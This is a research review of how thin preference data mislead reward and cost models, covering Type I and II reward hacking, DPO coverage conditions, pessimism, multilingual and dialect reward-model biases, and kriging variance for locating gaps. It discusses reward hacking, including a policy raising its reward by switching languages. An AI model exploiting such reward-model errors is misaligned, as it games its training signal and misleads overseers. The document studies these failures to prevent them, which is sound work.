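In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two ways thin data can mislead training. In Type I reward hacking, a poor option looks good by chance and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good option looks poor by chance and training makes it less likely. Even when the true rewards differ by 1, a single comparison favours the worse option 27% of the time.

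They prove that both can happen even with three options and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, most of the data cover the best option, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods still have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in average reward. In the Type II example, the starting model is already the best possible, and training has at least a 10% chance of making it worse by more than 0.1. These examples don't show how common the failures are with real preference data.

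A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not rule out either type, because it measures distance from that model without accounting for where the data are. In the Type I example, the starting model gives each option a probability of one third. Raising the poor option's probability to 58%, the most the example allows, adds a KL divergence of only 0.12.

Type II errors are also harder to notice afterwards. Training on a Type I error produces many bad outputs, which people can see and label. After a Type II error, the language model rarely writes the good option, so labels collected from its new outputs are unlikely to correct the mistake.

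### Coverage conditions

Theorists measure coverage by how many times more likely an output is under the trained model than under the distribution that supplied the labelled outputs. If this ratio is large for some outputs, a small average error on labelled outputs can become a large error after training. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the loss from optimising a wrong reward is at most β/2 times the largest such ratio times the variance of the remaining reward error. Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity bound has a similar form.

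*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two conditions on the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every output and every model that training could produce. Training could produce a model that always writes the same output, so the starting model must give every output at least a minimum probability. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, so the constant would have to be at least that large. Partial coverage limits the ratio only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

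Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, whereas reinforcement learning with a bounded reward needs only partial coverage. Suppose the starting model writes only two of three possible outputs. DPO can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still give each 5% less probability than it should, and the missing 5% goes to the third output. DPO doesn't penalise this because it applies its penalty only to outputs in the data, which don't include the third. Reinforcement learning prevents this by sampling from the model during training and applying the penalty to those samples.

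Partial coverage can be too weak to be useful. Raising a region from 0.1% to 50% of outputs makes it 500 times more likely but gives a KL divergence of only 2.8. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments, trained models had divergences of 27 to 69. A model could therefore stay well within the usual limits while half its outputs came from a region the reward model overrates.

### Pessimism and its cost

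One response is pessimism, which lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model is unsure about:

adjusted score = reward − λ × uncertainty

λ determines how much uncertainty counts. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this in best-of-n selection, estimating uncertainty from how badly a second network predicts the reward model's internal features. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

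However, selecting by low uncertainty alone gave 80.3% at n = 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it gave 22.1%, against 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preferring typical answers in the expected format, which are often correct in mathematics. That preference would be less useful in tasks where the best answer is unusual.

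Pessimism rejects good outputs in neglected regions along with bad ones. Suppose a familiar answer has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an unusual answer has a predicted reward of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8. Subtracting the uncertainty, with λ = 1, gives adjusted scores of 0.9 and 0.7, so the familiar answer is selected. If the unusual answer is in fact better by 0.5, the system returns an answer that is worse by 0.5 every time this choice comes up, and generating more outputs does not help. If more labels reduced the unusual answer's uncertainty to 0.3, its score would rise to 1.2 and it would be selected instead.

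Huang and colleagues' version of pessimism limits how far selection can move from the starting model, and it has a similar drawback. Its performance no longer collapses as n grows, but the bound on its loss includes a term equal to C times the strength of the pessimism. If the best outputs make up 0.01% of what the starting model writes instead of 1%, that term is 100 times as large. Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it holds back every unusual output, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

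Rashidinejad and Tian point out that standard pessimistic methods are only guaranteed to do as well as the best policy that the data cover, so these methods address Type I errors but not Type II. To address Type II errors, Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the influence of untrustworthy labels during training, which keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour where data are thin. This preserves the starting model's errors there as well as its good behaviour.

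Pessimism may have no effect when a gap consists of whole prompts. If every answer to a Welsh dosing question is about equally uncertain, the penalty lowers all their scores by about the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. With a cost model, pessimism raises the estimated cost, which could cause every answer to the Welsh question, including the correct one, to be classified as unsafe.

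## Do reward and cost models fail where data are thin?

Reward models often rank outputs less accurately in the languages, dialects and tasks that their training data rarely cover. But these areas tend to differ in other ways too. The tasks may be harder, the underlying language model may know the language less well, or the test items may be poorly translated. Few studies separate these causes, so there is good evidence that errors cluster in these areas but much weaker evidence that a lack of training comparisons causes them.

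### Robot reward models and missing failures

A robot reward model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot is following the instruction at each moment. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on 723 tasks from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people score real robots' attempts from 0 to 100. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on estimates of task progress. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score video frames.

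On pick-and-place tasks, the three models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. For tool use it was 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. The test had 427 pick-and-place tasks but only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks. Even if each tool-use task counts as only one independent comparison, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The drop from pick-and-place to tool use is therefore probably real, but the order of the harder task types is uncertain.

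Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data. Failures are expensive to collect and sometimes dangerous, and researchers often filter them out of robot datasets. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

However, a general shortage of failures doesn't explain why the models do worse on tool use than on pick-and-place, since datasets of successful demonstrations lack failures on both. Tool use is also harder to judge, because success can depend on details such as whether the robot puts an object down somewhere stable. Tian and colleagues arranged the task types by complexity and did not count the training examples for each, so the harder types may well also have fewer examples. Their explanation also concerns a whole class of missing outputs, the failures.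 These belong to the use distribution, because robots in use do fail, but more expert demonstrations would never supply them.

To test their explanation, the researchers added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | Little or no gain |
| Descriptions and video frames of real failures | About 8% better on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, but no real help with tool use |
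| Descriptions, frames and a score for each moment | About 10% better, even on tool use and pouring |

These gains suggest that the missing information was specific, since a description in words was not enough. But the failures came from the tasks GVL was then tested on. The descriptions summarised what the human judges had written about each task, and the judges' preferences determined which moment-by-moment scores went into the prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hints about particular tasks. Adding the same number of successful attempts instead would show whether the failures themselves helped. The researchers also tried this only with GVL, so it is unclear how much a reward model would gain from training on failures.

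Tian and colleagues discuss another possible cause, the models' lack of access to touch, force or sound. They argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because people can judge the attempts accurately without those signals.

### Four preference datasets and one test

For language models, Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity, or how well comparisons constrain the reward differences that matter in use, on four real datasets. They trained one reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, computing reward as a weighted sum over fixed Llama 3.1 8B embeddings. They tested all four models on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, after relabelling those pairs with another reward model.

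| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, produced the least accurate reward models, as the theory predicts. But both focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This mismatch between datasets means that reward models trained on either of the two face unfamiliar prompts in the test, and perhaps a different standard for what makes an output better. A gap within one dataset would lower accuracy on the sparsely covered pairs in its own test set, which can't be seen in a single accuracy figure per dataset.

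The datasets' ranking by connectivity also only partly matches their ranking by accuracy. SHP's connectivity is 1.7 times UltraFeedback's, but its accuracy is 3.8 percentage points lower. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy, although the accuracy difference is within the noise. With only four datasets, a random ordering would match the accuracy ranking at least this well about one time in five.

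Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins, the differences between the rewards of two outputs. However, these margins are calculated from the fitted rewards, so they may be a result of learning the task well rather than a cause. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback also has an advantage because its training and test prompts come from the same source.

### Languages and dialects

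Tests that report accuracy separately for each language come closer to showing gaps within the intended use. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,900 English test comparisons into 23 languages and tested 25 reward models on them. Models that score outputs directly, which developers train mainly on English, lost more than 8% of their accuracy on average, while general language models prompted to act as judges lost only 3%. One of the better scoring models was right on 80% of comparisons in Spanish but 64% in Hebrew.

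Accuracy was higher in languages with more available text, which is consistent with a shortage of comparisons causing the errors. But languages with few comparisons usually have little pretraining text as well, which could also explain the pattern. Gureja and colleagues used machine translation, had people check the results, and found that better translations led to higher accuracy, so some of the loss may come from poor translation of the test items. *mR3* (2025) describes weak performance outside English as a continuing problem, but relies on earlier studies for this, including Gureja and colleagues'. The results also show that reward models can generalise across languages, since even 64% in Hebrew is well above chance for a model whose training data may have contained hardly any Hebrew.

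Ranking accuracy can miss another kind of error, in which the same content gets different scores in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using four reward models and four prompted judges. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

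Zhou and colleagues then applied a single cut-off to all languages. The share of responses scoring above it differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though ranking accuracy was often above 90%. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its ranking accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. A safety filter with one cut-off would therefore let more harmful responses through in Ukrainian. A language model in training could also raise its reward by switching languages.

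A lack of comparisons between languages could explain part of this, since each language's scores would then have their own arbitrary zero. But arbitrary differences would vary from model to model, and these mostly favoured the same languages. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to give higher scores to text they find less predictable, although scores still differed by language after they accounted for this. They measured a language's resources by its web text, so the study links higher scores to unfamiliar languages but doesn't show how much a lack of comparisons within those languages contributes.

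Dialects allow a narrower test because the language stays the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to rewrite 1,843 English comparisons in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's phone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was in AAL.

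The researchers also used a dialect classifier to estimate how much AAL the public training data contained. Those datasets had average AAL scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts written by AAL speakers. The researchers suggest that this scarcity partly explains the lower accuracy. If it were the main cause, models with more AAL in their training data should lose less accuracy. Across the 13 models with public training data, the correlation between the AAL score and the loss of accuracy is about −0.3, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance, especially since the training scores are all so similar. The rewriting may also explain part of the loss. In an earlier evaluation, AAL-speaking students rated texts from one of the two rewriting tools only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness.

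In a later study, *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same problems in standard English and in AAL, with the same correct answers. On average, the reward was 0.43 higher with standard English for problems about algorithms, but 0.14 higher with AAL for planning problems, and all the effects were small compared with the variation between problems. This rules out a uniform penalty for AAL, but errors would also vary in direction if the training comparisons barely constrained how the models treat a dialect. Yang also found that nine language models without any reward training predicted AAL text less accurately than standard English. Part of the dialect gap may therefore come from pretraining, though Yang trained no models and so could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of reward training.

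### Cost models

There is even less direct evidence about cost models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the cost model from Dai and colleagues' method, when tested on 1,000 responses, flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

Missing data is an unlikely cause. Nearly half the test responses were safe, so safe responses were not rare, and the paper's proposed cost model, trained on the same data, classified most of them correctly. More likely, the older model put the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place, since adding a constant to every cost would produce the same pattern.

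To find coverage gaps, developers would need to measure a cost model's accuracy on each kind of harm. But if animal abuse, one of Dai and colleagues' 14 harm categories, made up 1% of a 1,000-response test, the test would have only ten examples of it. An accuracy of 50% on ten examples has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so the test would have to be much larger or deliberately include more of the rare harms.

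A brief literature search found no published results that break down a learned cost model's accuracy by harm category, and no experiment that removed one category's labels and measured the effect. The search did not cover safe reinforcement learning outside language models, such as work on robots that learn which movements are dangerous, where such experiments may exist.

### Causes other than too few labels

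Even plentiful comparisons can have little influence if the two outputs in each pair look similar to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show this from the usual training loss. For the last layer of the reward model, which turns the embedding into a score, the size of the update from one pair is:

update = (1 − σ(d)) × distance between the two embeddings

Here d is the chosen output's reward minus the rejected output's. The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is. If the model gives both outputs the same reward, this factor is 0.5, so the update is 5 for a pair with a distance of 10 and 0.5 for a pair with a distance of 1. A correct solution and one with a single wrong step may have very similar embeddings, so comparing them barely changes the reward model even when it ranks them wrongly.

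Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in updates to the whole network, among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. In RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest updates. The researchers then gave close pairs more weight in the loss and distant pairs less, and trained on the same 80,000 comparisons as before:

| Base model and training data | Reasoning accuracy, usual loss | Reasoning accuracy, reweighted loss |
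|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Accuracy in the other categories changed by less than three percentage points. Accuracy in reasoning improved without any new labels, so low accuracy in a category does not by itself show that it has too few labels.

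But this explanation overlaps with thin coverage. If the reward is a weighted sum over a fixed embedding, the information a label provides about the weights grows with the square of the distance between the two outputs. A pair ten times closer provides about a hundredth of the information, so the rewards in a region can be poorly determined even with thousands of labels. More labels would help there, but Xie and colleagues' results suggest that developers can first get more out of the labels they have.

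Labels can also be plentiful but misleading. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to patterns in their training data. Across these biases, one model's preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Further training on artificial pairs that penalised the biased choice reduced such errors by 6.9%. In a sense, those pairs filled a gap by supplying contrasts that the original data lacked, but counting the comparisons on each topic would not have revealed that gap.

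The quality of labels matters as well as their number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of comparisons into ten groups of equal size by estimated preference strength, then trained a separate reward model on each group. The models trained on the groups with the lowest estimates did worse than guessing, and those trained on the groups between the 20th and 40th percentiles did about as well as guessing. The remaining groups produced much better models. If labellers find rare topics confusing, researchers who only count labels could mistake poor labels for missing ones.

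Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes that reward models develop separate groups of neurons for rare inputs, and that these groups get too little training to score reliably. Liu gives a bound on the error for rare inputs that tightens as the number of rare training examples grows, but offers no proof or experiments, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test this by finding neurons that respond more strongly to rare inputs, changing their activity, and checking whether the rewards for those inputs change.

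### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Changing the training data is more informative than comparing areas that already differ. The closest experiment a brief search found is in *ToolRM* (2025), which describes a reward model for judging how AI agents use software tools. *ToolRM* replaced balanced sampling of the training data with random sampling while keeping the number of comparisons at 30,000. Average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.3%. But the average complexity of the data also fell, from 5.83 to 4.43, so the loss may have come from easier training examples instead of neglected areas.

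Asudeh and colleagues' experiment with criminal records is a better model, because they removed one group from a classifier's training data and then put its records back in stages. A similar experiment could show whether a reward model makes mistakes about drug doses because it has too few comparisons on them:

1. Collect 5,000 comparisons about drug doses and 60,000 about other topics, with the same labellers and instructions. Set aside 2,000 of the dosing comparisons at random for testing, and have several people label each.
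2. From the other 3,000, draw random training samples of 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Because the draws are random, difficulty, label quality and the distance between embeddings stay the same on average.
3. Train a reward model on each sample together with the same 60,000 other comparisons, always starting from the same language model. Repeat this with several random draws.
4. Measure accuracy on the dosing test, and on a second topic whose training comparisons never change.

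If accuracy on doses rises with the number of dosing labels while accuracy on the second topic stays level, missing labels are causing errors. If dosing accuracy is as high with no dosing labels as with 3,000, the network has learned what it needs from other topics and the gap is harmless. If dosing accuracy is still low with 3,000, the difficulty of the topic, poor labels or weak updates become more likely explanations. With 2,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so an effect of five points would be easy to see.

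Using the same starting model also removes the main problem with the language and dialect studies, because pretraining no longer varies with the number of comparisons. Repeating the experiment on an easy topic and a hard one would address the question the robot study leaves open. If the hard topic needs many more labels to reach the same accuracy, difficulty and scarcity make each other worse.

Measuring accuracy within one topic would not reveal the kind of shift Zhou and colleagues found between languages. The test should therefore also include comparisons that pair a dosing answer with an answer on another topic, and people should judge which response serves its user better. Running best-of-n selection with each reward model would show whether the remaining errors change which outputs users receive.

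A cheaper version could use an existing reward model to label everything, as Pukdee and colleagues did for their test pairs. This would hold label quality constant, but a reward model may learn another network's judgements more easily than people's. For a cost model, researchers could vary the labels for one category of harm in the same way. They would need to count missed harms and false alarms separately, because a model that flags nearly everything would otherwise appear to have no gap.

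## Kriging variance as a measure of missing data

Developers can measure the harm from a known gap by withholding labels. To find unknown gaps, they need to measure how poorly the data determine the reward of any given output, labelled or not. Kriging variance is the standard measure of this in statistics. It is the variance of a prediction at a point, given where the data lie and an assumption about how smoothly the predicted quantity changes.

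### From gold mines to computer models

In the early 1950s the South African mining engineer Danie Krige studied mines that chose which blocks of ore to dig by averaging the samples in and around each block. The blocks with the highest estimates turned out poorer than expected, the same winner's curse that affects best-of-n selection. Krige corrected for this by mixing each block's average with the average of the whole deposit. In the early 1960s Georges Matheron, in France, gave each sample its own weight, chosen to minimize the expected squared error, and named the method after Krige. *The origins of kriging* (Cressie, 1990) equates kriging with the best linear prediction in space.

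*Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) applied the idea to slow computer simulations. A simulation gives the same output every time it runs on the same inputs, so there is no measurement noise, and all the uncertainty is about inputs that nobody has tried. The paper treated the output as one random draw from a family of functions, which gives every prediction an error estimate. *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989) includes a simulation of how propane breaks down under heat, with two unknown rate constants. A kriging model fitted to nine runs chosen for that method predicted the output at 10,201 other settings with about an eighth to a tenth of the squared error of an ordinary quadratic fitted to a three-by-three grid.

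### The prediction and its variance

Kriging is easiest to explain as if labellers could state each output's reward f(x) directly, where x is the embedding of a prompt and output. It treats f as a Gaussian process, meaning the rewards of any finite set of outputs have a joint normal distribution. In the simplest version, their mean is zero. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the covariance between the rewards at x and x′. A high covariance means knowing one reward helps a lot in predicting the other.

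The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. With weights w, its expected squared error is

E[(f(x) − Σ wᵢf(xᵢ))²] = k(x, x) − 2wᵀk(x) + wᵀKw

The vector k(x) lists the covariances between the new output and each data point, and the matrix K contains the covariances among the data points. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Kw = k(x), so the best weights are K⁻¹k(x). Substituting them gives

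prediction = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

where y lists the observed rewards. In the variance, k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any data arrive, and the second term is the amount that the data remove. That amount is larger if the new output is closely related to the data points. The matrix K⁻¹ accounts for overlap, since two nearly identical data points provide little more information than one. If each observation has noise with variance σ², K + σ²I replaces K, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) derives in detail.

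### Two data points and a gap

The squared exponential kernel is a common choice. In one dimension, with unit variance, it is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between the rewards at two points falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three.

With two noise-free data points, the variance midway between them is 1 − 2a²/(1 + b), where a is the correlation between the midpoint and either data point and b is the correlation between the two points. At a spacing of one length scale, this is 1 − 2 × 0.78/1.61, or 0.03. At three length scales, it is 1 − 2 × 0.105/1.011, or 0.79.

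| Spacing | Length scale | Weight on each observed reward | Variance midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the data have removed only a fifth of the original uncertainty, and the prediction falls back towards the prior mean of zero. If both observed rewards are 1, the prediction is 0.64. The example has no noise, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels at both points, so more labels there could not reduce the variance of 0.79. One label midway between them would reduce it to zero.

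The third row uses the same data as the second but assumes a different length scale, and most of the apparent gap disappears. The effect is larger in the propane example. Sacks and colleagues calculated the average squared error to expect from nine runs under different true length scales, as a multiple of the variance of the random function. If the true length scale is 1.4 times the width of the region, the error is 0.000018. If it is 0.07 times the width, the error is 1.51, because nine runs then provide almost no information about the points between them. They also warn that there is no way to make even an intelligent guess at the length scale before the experiment.

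High variance alone does not distinguish a coverage gap from an out-of-distribution input, since the gene sequence may be as far from the labelled outputs as the Welsh dosing question. Sacks and colleagues score a set of runs by its average variance over the region of interest, and note that the average could be weighted. For preference data, the natural weights are the probabilities under the use distribution, which remove the gene sequence from the average and keep the Welsh question.

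### From rewards to comparisons

Since comparisons determine only differences between rewards, the quantity to map is the variance of a difference:

Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

The covariance between rewards matters. In the earlier example of three short and three long answers, every pair within a group was compared 100 times, but only four comparisons, all of the same pair, linked the groups. If the rewards start out independent, each with a variance of 1, all six have a variance of 0.27 or 0.28 after the comparisons, so a map of those variances would show nothing unusual. But the variance of the difference between two rewards is 0.026 within a group and 0.43 between groups when neither answer is in the linking pair.

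The 0.43 depends on the kernel too. If the kernel gives rewards within the same group a prior correlation of 0.9, on the assumption that length affects all three alike, the figure rises to 0.68. Assuming independence understates the uncertainty about anything a whole group shares.

Kriging can work with differences directly by treating each pair of outputs as one data point. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe the resulting "preference kernel", which follows from the covariance of two differences:

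k((A, B), (C, D)) = k(A, C) − k(A, D) − k(B, C) + k(B, D)

The harder problem is that a choice is not a number with Gaussian noise. The logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model makes the exact distribution of the rewards non-normal, so the formulas above no longer apply exactly. Laplace's approximation replaces that distribution with a normal one:

1. Find the rewards with the highest probability, given the labels and the prior.
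2. Measure how sharply the log-likelihood curves there. Each comparison contributes curvature equal to its information, p(1 − p), with p taken from the fitted rewards. Collect these in a matrix W.
3. Use (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ as the covariance matrix of the rewards.

Laplace's approximation can be quite good even with few labels. If two independent rewards have unit prior variance and all six labellers choose the first output, only the prior keeps the estimated difference finite. The approximation gives a mean difference of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.89, compared with exact values of about 1.92 and 0.92. The approximate mean is too low because the exact distribution is skewed towards larger differences.

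Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used this approach to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each with its own reward. People compared pairs of shots. The reward depended only on a shot's speed and angle, but could vary between targets in a way that a weighted sum of the two could not express. They modelled the labellers' choices with a probit model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of the logistic function. After fitting the rewards with Laplace's approximation, they computed a two-by-two covariance matrix for any new pair of shots, which is enough to calculate the variance of the difference between their rewards. They used the same uncertainty to choose the next pair to show. In simulations and a user study, the method learned from fewer comparisons than several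 alternatives. But they assumed a small number of features to keep the computation manageable, so their setting is much smaller than that of a reward model with thousands of features.

Their kernel also shows why the variance of a single reward is a poor map of missing comparisons. Since comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, they fix the reward of an arbitrary reference point c at zero:

k(a, b) = exp(−θ‖a − b‖²) − exp(−θ‖a − c‖² − θ‖b − c‖²)

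This is the kriging formula with c as a noise-free data point, so the variance is zero at c and low around it, even if no labeller has seen anything similar. Bıyık and colleagues write that fixing the zero introduces no assumption. That is true of the preferences the model can represent, but not of its initial uncertainty. Before any labels are collected, the difference in reward between c and a distant point has a variance of 1, while the difference between two points far from c and from each other has a variance of 2. Subtracting the reward at c from every reward would set the same zero without changing the variance of any difference.

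### The same formula for a linear reward head

A linear reward head computes the reward as a weighted sum over the embedding, r(x) = wᵀφ(x). A Bayesian version gives each weight a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². The covariance between two rewards is then

k(x, x′) = τ² φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)

This makes the linear head a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Write δ for the difference between the embeddings of two outputs, and δᵢ for that difference in the i-th labelled comparison. With Laplace's approximation, the variance of a reward difference is

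δᵀ (I/τ² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ)⁻¹ δ

A standard identity for inverting matrices turns this into the kriging formula, with 1/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) as the noise variance of each comparison. To check this with a two-entry embedding, suppose τ² = 1 and labellers make 100 comparisons, at near even odds, between outputs that differ by 1 in the first entry only. The original formula gives a variance in that direction of 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04. In the kriging formula, the 100 comparisons are equivalent to one observation with noise variance 4/100, so the variance is 1 − 1/(1 + 0.04), which is also about 0.04. The variance in the second entry, where the compared outputs never differ, is still 1.

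The linear version needs much less computation and memory. With 60,000 comparisons, the preference kernel needs a 60,000 by 60,000 matrix, which takes about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. An embedding with 4,096 entries needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which takes about 0.13 gigabytes. How well linear heads find gaps in real language models has to be tested empirically.

However, the linear kernel measures a different kind of gap. With the squared exponential kernel, uncertainty rises again far from the data. The linear kernel implies that the reward changes at a constant rate along each direction, so a direction that many comparisons have covered stays well determined however far along it an output lies. The linear kernel's variance can therefore reveal a direction that the comparisons don't cover, but not a gap in the data along a direction they do cover.

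### A bound on the largest error

The kriging variance also limits the error without any assumption that the reward is random. Each kernel defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made up of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different points, and the limits of such sums. Every function in the set has a norm, ‖f‖, which is larger for rougher functions. If the true reward f belongs to the set and the data have no noise, then

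|f(x) − prediction at x| ≤ ‖f‖ × √(kriging variance at x)

Approximation theorists call the square root in this bound the power function. The bound holds because the prediction error is the inner product of f with the part of the kernel function at x that the data points cannot reproduce. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the error is at most the norm of f times the norm of that part, which is the kriging standard deviation. The kriging standard deviation is therefore both the typical error for a random reward and the worst error for any fixed reward of norm 1. It is 0.89 at the middle of the three-length-scale gap. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) gives a corresponding worst-case interpretation for noisy observations.

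The power function can be tied to plain geometry through the fill distance h, the largest distance from any point of a region to its nearest data point. Wu and Schaback proved the key result in 1993. For Matérn kernels, a common family with an adjustable smoothness α, the simplified version in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* implies that, once h is small enough,

kriging variance ≤ C × h^(2α)

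where C is a constant. With α = 3/2, halving the fill distance divides this bound by eight. The fill distance that matters is the one around the point in question, so a hole in the data weakens the guarantee near the hole without affecting distant regions. This is the theoretical case for designs that minimise fill distance.

But halving the fill distance in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many points, which is about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and 10^30 times as many in 100. The bound is therefore of little use for embeddings with thousands of entries unless outputs effectively vary in only a few directions. *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) adds that the fill distance of randomly drawn points shrinks at almost the best possible rate. This result applies to very large samples, though, and does not rule out the gaps that random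 sampling leaves among rare prompts.

The bound also requires the true reward to belong to the kernel's function space. If it doesn't, the worst-case error "needs to bear no relation" to the actual error, according to *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026), which discusses the related problem of estimating integrals. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel are almost surely too rough to belong to that kernel's space, so the two interpretations of the standard deviation apply to different functions.

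### Why the variance can miss a sharp change

With a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise, the kriging variance depends only on where the data are, and the observed rewards y affect only the prediction. Geostatisticians' main objection to using the variance as a local measure of uncertainty is that two drilling sites with the same layout of samples get the same variance, even if the ore is uniform at one and erratic at the other. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) notes that the power function has the same limitation.

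Suppose two answers about a drug dose lie one length scale apart and both have a reward of 1. An answer with a misplaced decimal point lies between them and has a true reward of −1. Kriging predicts 1.10 for it with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the prediction is wrong by 12 standard deviations. The worst-case bound still holds, but only because the true reward function has a norm of at least 12, while the smoothest function through the two observed rewards has a norm of 1.1. Nobody could tell from the two labels that the true function is so much rougher.

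The kriging variance also doesn't reflect a change in reward when there are labels on both sides of it. If the observed rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 1, the reward clearly changes between the two points, but the variance midway is still 0.03.

The objection is slightly weaker for comparisons, because the curvature p(1 − p) depends on the fitted rewards, so the variance is higher for pairs in which one output is strongly favored. But at a given fitted difference, a label that contradicts the fit adds as much certainty as one that agrees with it.

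Because the kriging variance does not depend on the observed values, a team can calculate how much a batch of comparisons would reduce it before paying anyone to label them. Christen and Sansó use this property in *Advances in the Design of Gaussian Processes as Surrogate Models* to plan several simulation runs at once, updating the variance after choosing each run without waiting for the output.

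### Using the observed values

One reply to the objection is to estimate the kernel from the data, so that the variance depends on the observed rewards. In the two-point example with a spacing of one length scale, the maximum likelihood estimate of the overall variance is 0.62 if the observed rewards are 1 and 1, and 2.54 if they are 1 and −1. Two points are far too few for a serious estimate, but erratic data should widen the error bars, as they do here. However, the error bars widen by the same factor everywhere. The ranking of regions from most to least certain stays the same, so a team looking for gaps would still look in the same places. Estimating a single length scale can change the ranking, but it still assumes that the reward is equally smooth across the whole space.

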